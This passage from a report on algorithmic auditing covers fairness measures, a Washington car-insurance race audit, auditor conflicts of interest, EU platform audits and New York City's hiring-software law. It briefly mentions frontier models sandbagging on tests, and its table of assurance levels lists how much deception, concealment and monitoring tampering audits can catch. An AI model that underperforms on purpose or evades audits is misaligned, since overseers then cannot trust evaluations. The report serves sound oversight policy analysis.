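|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five years' experience or more | 500 | 225 (45%) | 200 | 90 (45%) |
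| Less than five years | 500 | 75 (15%) | 800 | 120 (15%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 1,000 | 210 (21%) |

Among applicants with similar experience, men and women have the same chance. Two auditors with the same data and correct arithmetic could therefore reach opposite results. An auditor who counts experience as a legitimate factor would find no gap and pass the software, while one who doesn't would still find a ratio of 0.70 and fail it.

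Whether experience is a legitimate criterion depends on the job. Five years' practice may matter a great deal for an accountant but very little for a job that someone can learn in a month. The reason the women have less experience may also matter. If employers in the industry used to turn women away, a rule that rewards experience carries the effects of that discrimination forward.

O'Neil and her co-authors describe the same dispute over mortgages. When Federal Reserve researchers compared how often lenders reject applicants of different races, they allowed for factors including the applicant's FICO score, a widely used credit score. Lenders would say that they should care about creditworthiness. But mortgage payments have long counted towards these scores, while rent began to count only in 2014, and only in some versions. This favours homeowners, and past discrimination in lending helps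 explain why black families are less likely to own their homes. O'Neil and her co-authors leave the dispute open because they regard it as a matter of ethics and policy rather than mathematics.

Explainable fairness at least lets people see what is in dispute. In *Dealing with High Impact AI*, a statement to a US Senate forum, O'Neil (2023) gives an invented example of the kind of conclusion she wants from an audit of student loans, which is that average interest rates differed by less than one percentage point between races after allowing for FICO scores. A borrower can understand that conclusion and object to the allowance for FICO scores, but would find it much harder to object to a certificate with no explanation.

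The method still needs someone with the authority to settle the objection. In ORCAA's slides, the regulator points out a difference, the industry offers a reason for it, and the regulator weighs the reason against the difference that remains. A lawsuit under Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, follows a similar order. The worker shows that a practice causes unequal effects, the employer shows that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative whose effects were less unequal.

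The 2026 opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel holds that a practice need only be "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and that selection procedures are presumed to be job-related. By that standard, an employer could justify the gap with almost any experience requirement. Someone applying a stricter standard of legitimacy could conclude from the same table that the software is discriminatory.

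### A real audit: car insurance in Washington

US lenders have tested their algorithms for discrimination for decades, but *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) is the first empirical account of how they do it. ORCAA itself has done an audit of car insurance whose calculations are public. The insurance regulator in Washington, D.C., the Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking (DISB), hired the firm to find out whether drivers of different races pay different prices. DISB's *Evaluating Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance*, released in November 2024, covers single-driver, single-vehicle policies from 2019 to 2021.

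DISB would call premiums racially equitable if the average premiums of racial groups differed by a small enough amount after accounting for allowed factors. It set no limit on the difference, saying that it wanted to measure it first. It allowed factors that it did not expect to be strongly correlated with race, such as sex, and factors with a "rational explanation", meaning that an ordinary consumer could follow a plausible story about why they affect the risk of a loss.

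ORCAA began with a regression, an equation that estimates how an outcome varies with other characteristics:

P = α + β₁·API + β₂·Black + β₃·Hispanic + ε

P is the annual premium. "API" equals 1 for a driver of Asian or Pacific Islander origin and 0 for anyone else, and "Black" and "Hispanic" work the same way. White drivers have 0 for all three, so α is their average premium. ε is the part of each driver's premium that the other terms don't account for. The important number is β₂, the average difference in premium between black and white drivers. White drivers paid $705 on average and black drivers paid $1,031, so β₂ is $326.

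ORCAA then added the allowed factors in turn, starting with age:

P = α + β₁·API + β₂·Black + β₃·Hispanic + β₄·DriverAge + ε

Now β₂ is roughly the difference between black and white drivers of the same age. It fell to $295 when driving record, the age of the car and one more factor were added to the equation. With the full list of allowed factors, which included marital status, coverage limits and any earlier lapse in insurance, it was $271, so those factors explained about a sixth of the gap.

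The remaining $271 gap is a weaker finding than it sounds, because its size depends on which factors the regression includes. Insurers calculate premiums mechanically from rating plans that do not use race, so, as DISB acknowledges, the gap would have vanished if ORCAA had included every characteristic in the plans. With no factors included, the gap is $326. DISB had not collected credit-based insurance scores, discounts for homeowners or the value of the car, although ORCAA counted the car's value as a legitimate factor in its own 2022 slides.

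The choice of outcome matters even more. For car insurance, the slides recommend comparing loss ratios instead of premiums. A loss ratio (LR) is the amount an insurer pays in claims divided by the premiums it collects, and the regression is

LR = c + β₁·Race + ε

where "Race" is 1 for white, Asian or Pacific Islander customers and 0 for everyone else. If the insurer wins acceptance for the car's value and the credit score, the auditor adds them:

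LR = c + β₁·Race + β₂·Value + β₃·FICO + ε

If β₁ is still large and statistically significant, the disparity is unexplained. A low loss ratio means the insurer keeps more of the customer's money for expenses and profit, so the slides' approach would detect an insurer that makes an unusually large profit from black customers.

In Washington, by contrast, insurers paid out 60 cents in claims for every dollar of premium from black drivers and 36 cents for every dollar from white drivers, on the policies from 2019 and 2020 for which DISB could compare the two. Black drivers paid 1.44 times as much as white drivers, but their average losses were 2.38 times as high. An auditor would conclude from the premiums that black drivers paid too much, but might conclude from the loss ratios that they paid too little.

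Consumer advocates and insurers each cited the figures that supported their position. Consumer Federation of America's *Landmark Washington Report on Unintentional Bias Finds Racial Premium Gap* (2024) calls for changes to prevent "marketplace unfairness". NAMIC, a trade association of insurers, replied that the Washington study does not support the idea of unfair discrimination, even with a method NAMIC considers flawed.

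DISB argues that past claims could not account for much of the $271 gap, because each claim raised a driver's next premium by only about $30 and more than 80% of drivers in every group had no claims. This shows that insurers charge little for past claims. Insurers would still say in their defence that the other factors they charge for, such as credit scores, predict future claims, and DISB's argument does not rule that out. DISB also notes that wealthier drivers can pay for small repairs themselves and have better roads and safer parking. Higher claims among black drivers therefore do not show that they drive worse.

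ORCAA's slides propose a balancing test for factors that predict losses but also track race. To test credit scores, the auditor divides the share of variation in loss ratios that credit scores explain by the share of variation in credit scores that race explains. If the shares were 4% and 8%, the result would be 0.5. The slides leave the passing mark blank, so 0.5 could be a pass or a fail.

This version of the test is also flawed, because a factor can fail it when the insurer has priced that factor accurately. If customers with poor credit scores pay more and cost more in the same proportion, credit scores will hardly predict loss ratios. In DISB's later description, the test avoids this problem by measuring how well a factor predicts the frequency or size of claims. The department did not run such a test but thinks designing one would be worthwhile.

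### Guessing people's race

Insurers do not ask customers about race, so ORCAA had to estimate it. The firm used Bayesian-improved first name surname geocoding (BIFSG), which combines census data on a person's surname and neighbourhood with separate data on first names to estimate the probability that the person belongs to each of seven racial and ethnic categories. ORCAA gave every driver the most probable label, so a driver with a 55% chance of being black and a 45% chance of being white counted as black.

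Estimates of race can be right on average and still wrong about many individuals. Suppose the true gap between black and white drivers is $400, but one in ten people with each label belongs to the other group. If the errors are random, the measured gap is only 80% of the true one, or $320. An insurer could then pass an audit with a $350 limit even though its true gap is over the limit.

The errors are unlikely to be random, because the guess depends partly on the address. Black drivers in mostly white neighbourhoods are more likely to be mislabelled. If they also pay different premiums from other black drivers, the measured gap could be too large or too small. ORCAA also could not place about 6% of the addresses in a census block and had to rely on names for those customers.

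An auditor can instead survey people or match the records with another source, as O'Neil suggests. Employers often have better records than insurers, but this could change. *The Big Ten*, the law firm Constangy's account of the EEOC's agenda, lists a proposal to rescind recordkeeping requirements as well as the guidelines.

### When fairness measures conflict

Better data would not settle every disagreement, because a system can be fair by one reasonable measure and unfair by another. Suppose that an employer somehow knows which applicants would do the job well. In group A, half of the 1,000 applicants are suitable, and in group B, 30% are. These proportions are the groups' base rates. The software is equally good at finding suitable people in both groups, and its selections are equally reliable:

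| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 500 | 300 |
| Suitable applicants selected | 350 | 210 |
| Unsuitable applicants selected | 150 | 90 |
| Precision: share of those selected who are suitable | 70% | 70% |
| Miss rate: share of suitable applicants not selected | 30% | 30% |
| False positive rate: share of unsuitable applicants selected | 30% | 13% |

An employer could fairly say that selected applicants are equally likely to be suitable whichever group they come from, and that suitable applicants from both groups have the same chance of being selected. But an unsuitable applicant from group A is more than twice as likely to get an interview as one from group B. The software selects 500 people from group A and 300 from group B, so the impact ratio is 0.60, well below four-fifths.

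No clever programming will remove the difference in false positive rates while the rest of the table stays as it is. Write b for the base rate, v for the precision and m for the miss rate. Among n applicants, bn are suitable, and the software selects bn(1 − m) of them. Those people are a fraction v of everyone selected, so the number of unsuitable people selected is bn(1 − m)(1 − v)/v. Dividing by the number of unsuitable applicants, (1 − b)n, gives

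false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If precision is 70% and the miss rate is 30%, a group's false positive rate is 0.3 × b/(1 − b), where b is its base rate. The false positive rate is therefore 30% for a group with a base rate of 50%, and about 13% for a group with a base rate of 30%. The two groups' false positive rates can match only if their base rates are equal, the software never selects an unsuitable person, or the employer accepts precision or miss rates that differ between groups.

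A false positive in hiring helps the applicant, but in a criminal court it can lead to someone losing his freedom. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, had nearly twice the false positive rate for black defendants as for white ones. A false positive here was a defendant whom the tool marked as high risk but who did not go on to reoffend. COMPAS did meet another standard, calibration, under which people with the same score reoffend at about the same rate whatever their race. Academics have argued since then about which standard matters. An ethical matrix would show who suffers from each kind of error, though it would not resolve that argument.

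The base rates may be wrong. Nobody observes suitability directly, so an employer would probably estimate it from managers' ratings of past staff. If managers underrate people from group B, the group's true base rate is higher than 30%, and every percentage in the table that depends on suitability is also wrong.

Bambauer and Zarsky (2025), writing in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, complain that regulators mostly fail to explain which form of fairness should prevail when two conflict, yet tolerate little shortfall on any of them. A vendor could then fail an audit whatever it did. O'Neil thinks programmers should not make this kind of choice. In Cato Unbound's *Why We Need Accountable Algorithms*, she describes a California group that wanted to predict which calls about possible child abuse require a visit. Missing a case can leave a child in danger, and a false alarm can end with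 a child taken from a harmless family. Someone has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed case, and O'Neil wants data scientists only to translate that decision into code.

### Repair and the cockpit

When an investigation leaves a disparity unexplained, ORCAA considers its work done. It locates and measures problems, and leaves the client and its experts to solve them. An employer might retrain the software, remove a stand-in such as unbroken employment, or move the boundary of the high tier. It should then repeat all the measurements, because improving one result can worsen another. If the employer raised the impact ratio in the last example to 0.80 by selecting 100 more people from group B, it would have to take them from further down the ranking, and precision for that group would probably fall. The employer might also stop using the software. O'Neil and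 her co-authors accept that some systems behave too inconsistently for anyone to measure the risk, which may be a reason not to use them.

The next step is monitoring, which O'Neil compares to watching the dials in a cockpit. Engineers test a plane before it leaves the factory, but pilots still need instruments to fly it. The main harms from the ethical matrix become the dials, and their limits become redlines. For the invented employer, one dial might show the impact ratio for each month's applicants, with a redline at 0.80. Another might show the share of low-ranked applications that a recruiter would have wanted to see. *Algorithm Audits* (2025), a set of slides for California legislators, distinguishes a warning from an intervention. One bad month with 50 applicants might deserve only a warning, since chance could easily explain it. Six bad months in a row should lead someone to switch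 the ranking off.

The slides' real example is a settlement between the US Justice Department and Meta, the owner of Facebook, over housing advertisements. The department had accused Meta of using software that showed the advertisements unequally by race and sex. Meta now has to compare the people who were eligible to see an advertisement with those who saw it. The measure is the earth mover's distance, which is how much one distribution would have to shift to match the other. If women are 50% of the eligible audience but 40% of the actual one, the distance is ten percentage points. The targets tighten over time, and an independent monitor checks the results. This regime defines the harm, measures it and sets a limit on it. Unlike most audits, it is also backed by a court settlement.

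### Do the statistics measure what matters?

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, doubts that better measurement of algorithms will help people much. He argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. He thinks fairness is a property of the whole institution that makes a decision, including the staff who act on a score and any procedure for appeal.

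His best evidence comes from Kentucky, where judges began receiving risk scores when setting bail. White defendants benefited more than black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did, not because the scores were more biased than the judges. An auditor who examined only the scores would have missed this cause.

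Narayanan also thinks audits for bias distract from whether hiring software works. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let independent auditors check whether its scores predict performance at work. When journalists tested Retorio, a program that assesses applicants on video, it gave the same video a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Software whose scores are unrelated to job performance can pass a bias audit, as a random ranking would. Narayanan believes such software still harms applicants, who have to perform for a machine to get a job in a shop or a call centre.

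Auditors have a good reply to part of this criticism. ORCAA audits an algorithm in a particular use rather than in isolation. In O'Neil's hiring example, one dial counts who gets an interview, so it would show the effect if managers responded to scores differently, as Kentucky's judges did. The ethical matrix can also cover suitable applicants of any sex who rank too low, and people who cannot appeal. The bookshelf test was an audit in the broad sense, and it shows that auditors can discover that a product does not work if they look. Geiger and Tandon, in the *International Journal of Communication*, go further and want auditing to help the public challenge both algorithms and the institutions that use them.

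The reply defends audits as O'Neil designs them better than it defends the audits that vendors advertise, since a client can pay for an impact ratio and get nothing more. Narayanan thinks the statistics can at best serve as diagnostics, warning that something may be wrong with the wider system, and should never become constraints that a company merely has to satisfy. His view is close to O'Neil's idea of a dial, but not to her idea of a law that lets a company use any algorithm that has passed its audit.

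Narayanan would let democratic politics decide how much disparity is acceptable. ORCAA's method leaves much of that decision to negotiation between regulators and companies, though DISB held a public hearing and invited comments before its study. The Washington audit measured real outcomes, as Narayanan demands, by using the premiums people paid and not examining the insurers' models. Its results also support his view that the cause of a disparity may lie outside any algorithm. The responses DISB suggests considering include changes to infrastructure, direct subsidies and tax credits, none of which an insurer could provide by fixing its software.

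## Who audits, who pays and what the auditor may see

For the car insurance audit in Washington, the regulator chose the auditor and published the results. Most algorithmic auditors work instead for the company whose product they examine. That company picks the auditor, pays the fee, decides what the auditor may see and often decides who may read the report.

### The client's money

O'Neil told AlgorithmWatch that this conflict of interest is hard to resolve. The worst developers would never hire her. ORCAA's contract with Rentlogic did not oblige the company to release its audit, and O'Neil said her firm had "very little leverage on such matters" in 2020, even with its own clients. A client can keep a bad report private, so published audits are probably more favourable than average.

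The conflict can distort results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a vendor's hiring software is a borderline case that each competent auditor independently has a 50% chance of passing. The vendor talks to three firms and hires whichever sounds most favourable. The chance that at least one of the three would pass the software is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, so shopping around can make a pass much more likely than choosing a firm at random.

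*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for auditing the developers of frontier models. It points out that evaluators also depend on a developer's goodwill for access to its future models, which may tempt them to soften their findings. Several of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate models, so they know the problem at first hand and would benefit from more demand for audits.

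Critics often compare paid audits with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that packaged mortgages into securities paid agencies such as Moody's to rate them, and could switch agencies if they disliked the rating. The US government's inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. The fee cannot fully explain the failure of these ratings, because companies also paid for ratings of their ordinary bonds, which held up much better. Mortgage securities were newer and more complicated, and a few large banks brought in much of the business. Paid audits of frontier models are also new and complicated, and much of the business comes from a few large developers.

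Failures in audits of hiring software may be harder to notice than failures in credit ratings. Investors eventually notice when a bad mortgage security stops paying, but applicants hurt by a bad ranking usually never find out. However, a second auditor could check an impact ratio by repeating the calculation with the same data, whereas a credit rating was a forecast.

Supporters of audits prefer to compare them with financial auditing. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article from an advocacy group, says that accounting firms risk their reputations when they approve a company's books. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. But the risk to its reputation did not stop Andersen from approving them. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects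 auditors and can punish them. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, but those auditors now work under detailed accounting rules and the board's inspections. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, want a similar system for AI, with compulsory audits by professionals who follow set standards under government oversight.

### What each kind of access reveals

Even an independent auditor can miss a fault if she has too little access to the system. Farley and Lansang imagine an insurer that uses AI to set its prices. An auditor submits test applications and finds that people in certain parts of town pay more, but she can't tell why from the outputs alone. When she gets access to the insurer's systems, she finds that they rely on old data from when those areas had many young drivers and more reported accidents.

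An auditor of hiring software who can only submit invented applications may learn that the software marks down older people. She needs logs of past decisions to know how it treated real applicants at a particular employer. Internal documents might show that the vendor knew about the problem, though the vendor wrote them and may have left things out. The training data could show that the model learned from years in which the employer hired few women. With access to the model's internals, such as the numerical weights it learned in training, she can trace which details of an application raise its score. Staff can tell her things that nobody wrote down, such as that recruiters never open a file below the top tier.

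The best-known argument for deep access is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Casper, Ezell and colleagues. They argue that auditors who see only outputs can miss failures and struggle to explain the ones they find. With access to a model's internals, auditors can search for failures more efficiently and modify the model to find out what others could make it do. Companies worry that this access would expose trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work under legal, physical and technical restrictions, for instance on the company's premises.

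For most hiring software, an auditor needs the logs and the applicants' ages, sexes and races more than the model's weights, since the auditor can calculate an impact ratio without examining the weights. Access to internals matters more for frontier models, because the auditor is looking for rare and dangerous behaviour and a model may perform below its ability in a test (sandbagging).

Brundage and colleagues sort audits of frontier developers into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much confidence they justify:

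| Level | Access | Can detect | Can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Outputs of several versions and a few internal documents, for weeks or a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Any intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Also partial access to internals, samples of logs and training data, and interviews with staff, for months | Cherry-picked test results; policies that staff do not follow | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
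| AAL-3 | Full access to models, data and staff, for years | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring system itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks, including of hardware, and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

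Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, and they call their cost estimates very uncertain. Someone other than the developer would have to pay only from AAL-3 upwards. At AAL-1, then, the auditor takes most of what the developer tells her on trust, and the developer may also be paying her. Below AAL-3 they still ask for some safeguards, such as disclosure of conflicts of interest and, at AAL-2, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

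Companies also influence what there is to see. Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, model a company that chooses how explainable to make its algorithm when it knows a regulator may audit it. The company's expected fine is

(1 − p) × m × η × F

where p is the probability that the algorithm complies with the law, m is the probability of an audit, η is the probability that an audit catches a violation, and F is the fine. Suppose that p is 80%, m is 50% and F is $10 million. If audits catch 80% of violations in an explainable algorithm, the expected fine is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 × $10 million, or $800,000. If they catch only 20% of violations in an opaque one, it is $200,000. Opacity saves the company $600,000 in expected fines, though it also makes compliance more expensive, because the company understands its own product less well.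 If that extra expense is below $600,000, the threat of an audit gives the company a reason to make its algorithm harder to understand.

When explainability does not affect η, the model gives the opposite result, and companies always invest in explainability because it makes compliance cheaper. The model does not establish which case is more realistic, which is an empirical question. A law could reduce the danger by setting a minimum level of explainability, as Lambin and Raizonville suggest, or by giving auditors enough access to catch violations in opaque systems too.

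### Platform audits in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act tests compulsory audits on a large scale. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the Act, whose requirements range from handling complaints to assessing "systemic risks" such as harm to children. The platform publishes the auditor's report and its own reply. Peers (2026) writes in *Digital Services Act* that the European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act, and brought ChatGPT under the strictest rules in August 2026.

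The large accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to Albert (2025) in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) warned before those reports came out, in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, that the "standardising grip" of traditional auditors might suppress more ambitious methods.

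The EU's detailed rules, which Eurlexa reproduces, require auditors to judge each obligation with "a reasonable level of assurance" and to call the result positive, positive with comments or negative. The rules settle how sure the auditor must be, but not what counts as compliance, and the Act uses words such as "timely" and "frequently" that need defining. When EY audited Facebook, it applied a standard that Facebook had partly written. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found that EY copied out the text of the law and added Facebook's own definitions where there were any. EY's contract excluded opinions on how to interpret the law. Facebook defines a timely response to a complaint as one within 72 hours, and considers that a user breaks the rules "frequently" from the seventh violation in a year.

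The Act entitles auditors to all relevant data, including data about algorithms, so limited access does not explain why these audits are weak. EY nevertheless declined to give "any form of assurance" on the design, operation and monitoring of YouTube's algorithmic systems. Holznagel found similar statements from KPMG and Deloitte.

A platform can receive a negative overall opinion for failing only a few obligations. Compact's *From regulation to reality*, an article by KPMG staff, reports adverse or qualified opinions for 18 of the 19 platforms in the first round. In the second round, 19 of 23 platforms received a negative overall opinion, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). But only 11% of opinions on individual obligations were negative in the first round, and 6% in the second. If a platform had 40 obligations and an independent 6%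 chance of failing each, its chance of failing at least one would be 1 − 0.94⁴⁰, or about 92%.

KPMG calls this steady improvement. The platforms may well have improved, but KPMG is one of the auditors, and its percentages leave out obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion. In the second round, Wikipedia had the largest share of negative opinions and Stripchat, a pornography site, had a perfect record, though few people would consider Wikipedia the more dangerous of the two. The most common failure, in 43% of reports, concerned telling people promptly what happened to content they had reported and how to challenge the decision. No platform received a negative opinion on the Act's specific rules for recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what users see.

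A platform can replace a demanding auditor, as X, formerly Twitter, did. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one in the first round to give negative opinions on how a platform assessed and reduced systemic risks. X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data, but failed to produce it. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, saying that the Commission was still investigating and that the law was unclear. It then replaced FTI with BDO.

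BDO followed its industry group's advice that auditors should, in many cases, reach no conclusion on matters the Commission is investigating. EY had also reached no conclusion on such matters for Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG for TikTok, on the grounds that the Commission might hold evidence they had not seen. Albert thinks they also feared liability if the Commission later disagreed with them. Holznagel finds nothing in the Act that allows such gaps, which occur where a regulator already suspects a violation.

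The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules, but it relied on its own findings, so the fine is not evidence that the audit worked. In 2026 FTI judged another client, Pornhub, non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, write that Pornhub again refused to check ages across its site, arguing that checks would drive people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. Pornhub kept FTI after the first bad result, so paying clients do not always drop an auditor that criticises them, but they can still ignore its findings.

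### Audit-washing

Some critics fear that a weak audit does harm as well as wasting money. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* describes how inadequate audits give false assurance that a company complies with laws or norms. The company gets credit for complying without doing the work that requires, and people may trust a harmful system more than if nobody had examined it.

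The report's best example is Google, which had to obtain outside privacy assessments under a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. One assessment suggested perfect compliance, although during the same period courts had ruled against Google in cases suggesting it had broken wiretapping law. Such assessments measure a company against its own goals, as EY partly did with Facebook.

Its longest example, a civil rights audit that Facebook commissioned in 2018, fits less well, because the result was hardly a whitewash. In their 89-page final report, published in 2020, the auditors called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights", and the report produced damaging headlines. Facebook promised to adopt more of the proposals, but not all, and nobody could force it to. The head of one civil rights group called the recommendations "a road map without a vehicle" unless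 Facebook acted on them.

These cases show that a company can pass a review while courts are finding fault with it, and can commission an honest review and ignore much of it. They do not show how much a clean report changes what customers or regulators believe, or whether it prolongs harm. Most overall audit opinions under the Digital Services Act are negative, so those audits are unlikely to reassure readers about a platform as a whole. The greater danger is that a reader who sees no negative opinions on recommender systems will conclude that the algorithms are safe.

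### Remedies, enacted and proposed

Some of the strongest evidence on how to fix the conflict of interest comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied with the limit, and their plants cut pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, it is hard to tell how much the source of the money mattered on its own. Repeating a measurement of chimney smoke is also easier than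 checking an auditor's judgement about whether an algorithm is fair.

For AI, pooled fees are still only a proposal. Brundage and colleagues mention industry levies and regulator-run funds, as well as payment by insurers, who lose money if they misjudge a risk. They recommend no particular funding arrangement, because they consider the evidence too limited. A proposed industry-funded body for frontier models in the United States would be one version of pooled fees.

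Some regulators can already choose an auditor. Britain's Online Safety Act lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, obtain a report from a "skilled person" it has chosen or approved. Terzis and colleagues describe this as a way of helping Ofcom investigate a platform. The EU's Digital Markets Act lets the Commission appoint outside auditors for its inspections. These powers stop a company from choosing a lenient auditor, but they suit investigations better than routine checks, since a regulator would need a large staff to choose and supervise an auditor for every employer that uses hiring software.

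O'Neil's remedy is to publish audit methods, which would cost little and work well for an impact ratio. The Digital Services Act already makes platforms publish their audit reports, but KPMG found that the reports were inconsistent about how auditors had tested each obligation, so a rule would have to specify exactly what to disclose. Auditors of frontier models also need to keep some tests secret, or developers could train their models to pass them.

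Accreditation is meant to keep out incompetent or dishonest auditors. California enacted a version of it in September 2026. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state must set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out audits needed for compliance with state law. OpenAI supported the laws, but a software trade association objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. According to Albert, Britain's audit regulator fined BDO, an established accounting firm, £6.5 million in 2025 for faking audit evidence over several years. Registration alone would not have prevented this, but the fine shows that a regulator that inspects auditors can penalise misconduct. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier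 AI, with the power to withdraw accreditation.

Making auditors liable for careless work would give them a financial reason to be more thorough. But US courts have traditionally been reluctant to let anyone except the client sue a negligent auditor, which could make it hard for a rejected job applicant to bring a case. If Albert is right that fear of liability led auditors to withhold opinions in the European audits, heavier liability could lead them to withhold more, unless the law also requires them to reach a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection only for auditors who follow established good practice.

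US legislators have most eagerly taken up the idea of the independent verification organisation, a private body that the state licenses or approves to check AI products against set standards. Europe's notified bodies, which assess some products before sale, have a similar role. California's other new law sets criteria for designating such organisations. Fathom, a group that promotes the model, announced that Connecticut's legislature had passed a voluntary pilot. The Virginia General Assembly (2026) has ordered a feasibility study, and a bill introduced in the Minnesota Legislature would create a licence. Digital Policy Alert's *Operational licence requirement for independent verification organisation* (2026) lists a discussion draft for a federal licence. Licensing lets the state revoke a bad verifier's licence, but if developers can choose among licensed verifiers, they can still look for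 a lenient one.

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits of frontier developers. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor checks whether each developer complies with the law's rules on safety frameworks, the documents that set out how developers will manage catastrophic risks. Each developer writes its own framework, so it partly sets the standard for its own audit, as Facebook did. But the law guarantees the auditor access to all necessary materials.

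Finding enough auditors may be difficult. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) complains that the law describes a profession that does not exist. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of frontier models. A shortage would give good auditors more bargaining power, but it could also attract firms that can write audit reports but know little about AI.

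Under the Illinois law, the developer must publish the audit report but may redact whatever it considers necessary to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. Somebody independent could check those redactions, as the evaluation group METR once did when it read the unredacted version of a developer's safety document and told the public whether the redactions were reasonable. The state would be the obvious choice to do this in Illinois, but the law gives it no explicit right to see the full report.

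## New York City's audit law for hiring software

New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023, long enough to see how employers, auditors and the city behave under such a law. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers from using a hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer only has to publish how people of each sex and race fare under the software, and may keep using it regardless of the results. News outlets reported at the time that companies would have to prove their software free of racism and sexism, but the law does not require this.

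### Which tools count

The law covers software that gives applicants a score, ranking, classification or recommendation, if the employer uses this output to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly in its final rule. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors.

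The law applies if an employer bases its decision 40% on the software's score, 30% on experience and 30% on a written test, because the score counts for more than any other factor. It does not apply if the score and the test each count for 50%, even though the software then has more influence. Few recruiters use explicit percentages, so employers have considerable freedom to decide which case describes their process.

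If a recruiter reads only the 40 top-ranked applications out of 400, the ranking software probably needs an audit, because the ranking alone determines which applications go unread. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of answers to common questions, confirms that the law covers early screening. But the law does not cover software that searches a résumé bank for people to invite to apply, because those people have not applied for a specific position. The job must also have a link to New York City, such as an office there where the employee works at least part of the time.

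### The audit and the published ratios

The auditor must not have helped develop, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city does not approve auditors. A vendor can commission one audit for all its customers, but each employer remains responsible for making sure an audit took place.

The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as black women. For a tool that selects people, she compares selection rates. For a tool that scores people, she compares "scoring rates", the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The law doesn't require ratios for age or disability, so an audit could satisfy it without testing for the age discrimination that applicants allege in their claim against Workday.

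The figures should come from the tool's real use. If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data, but DCWP has set no standard for statistical significance or test data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules also leave the auditor to work out how to access the algorithm and interpret the evidence.

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on the employment section of its website. The summary gives the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants, the rates and ratios for each group, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data but must still report the group's size and rate.

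The law sets no minimum impact ratio. The city's rule illustrates the audit with an invented tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In the example, 75% of Hispanic men and 25% of Asian women score above the median, so the impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33. An employer that published these results would meet the audit requirement and could keep using the tool. DCWP confirms this in its guidance and adds that employers must still obey other laws against discrimination, which a different city agency enforces.

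### What an applicant may ask for

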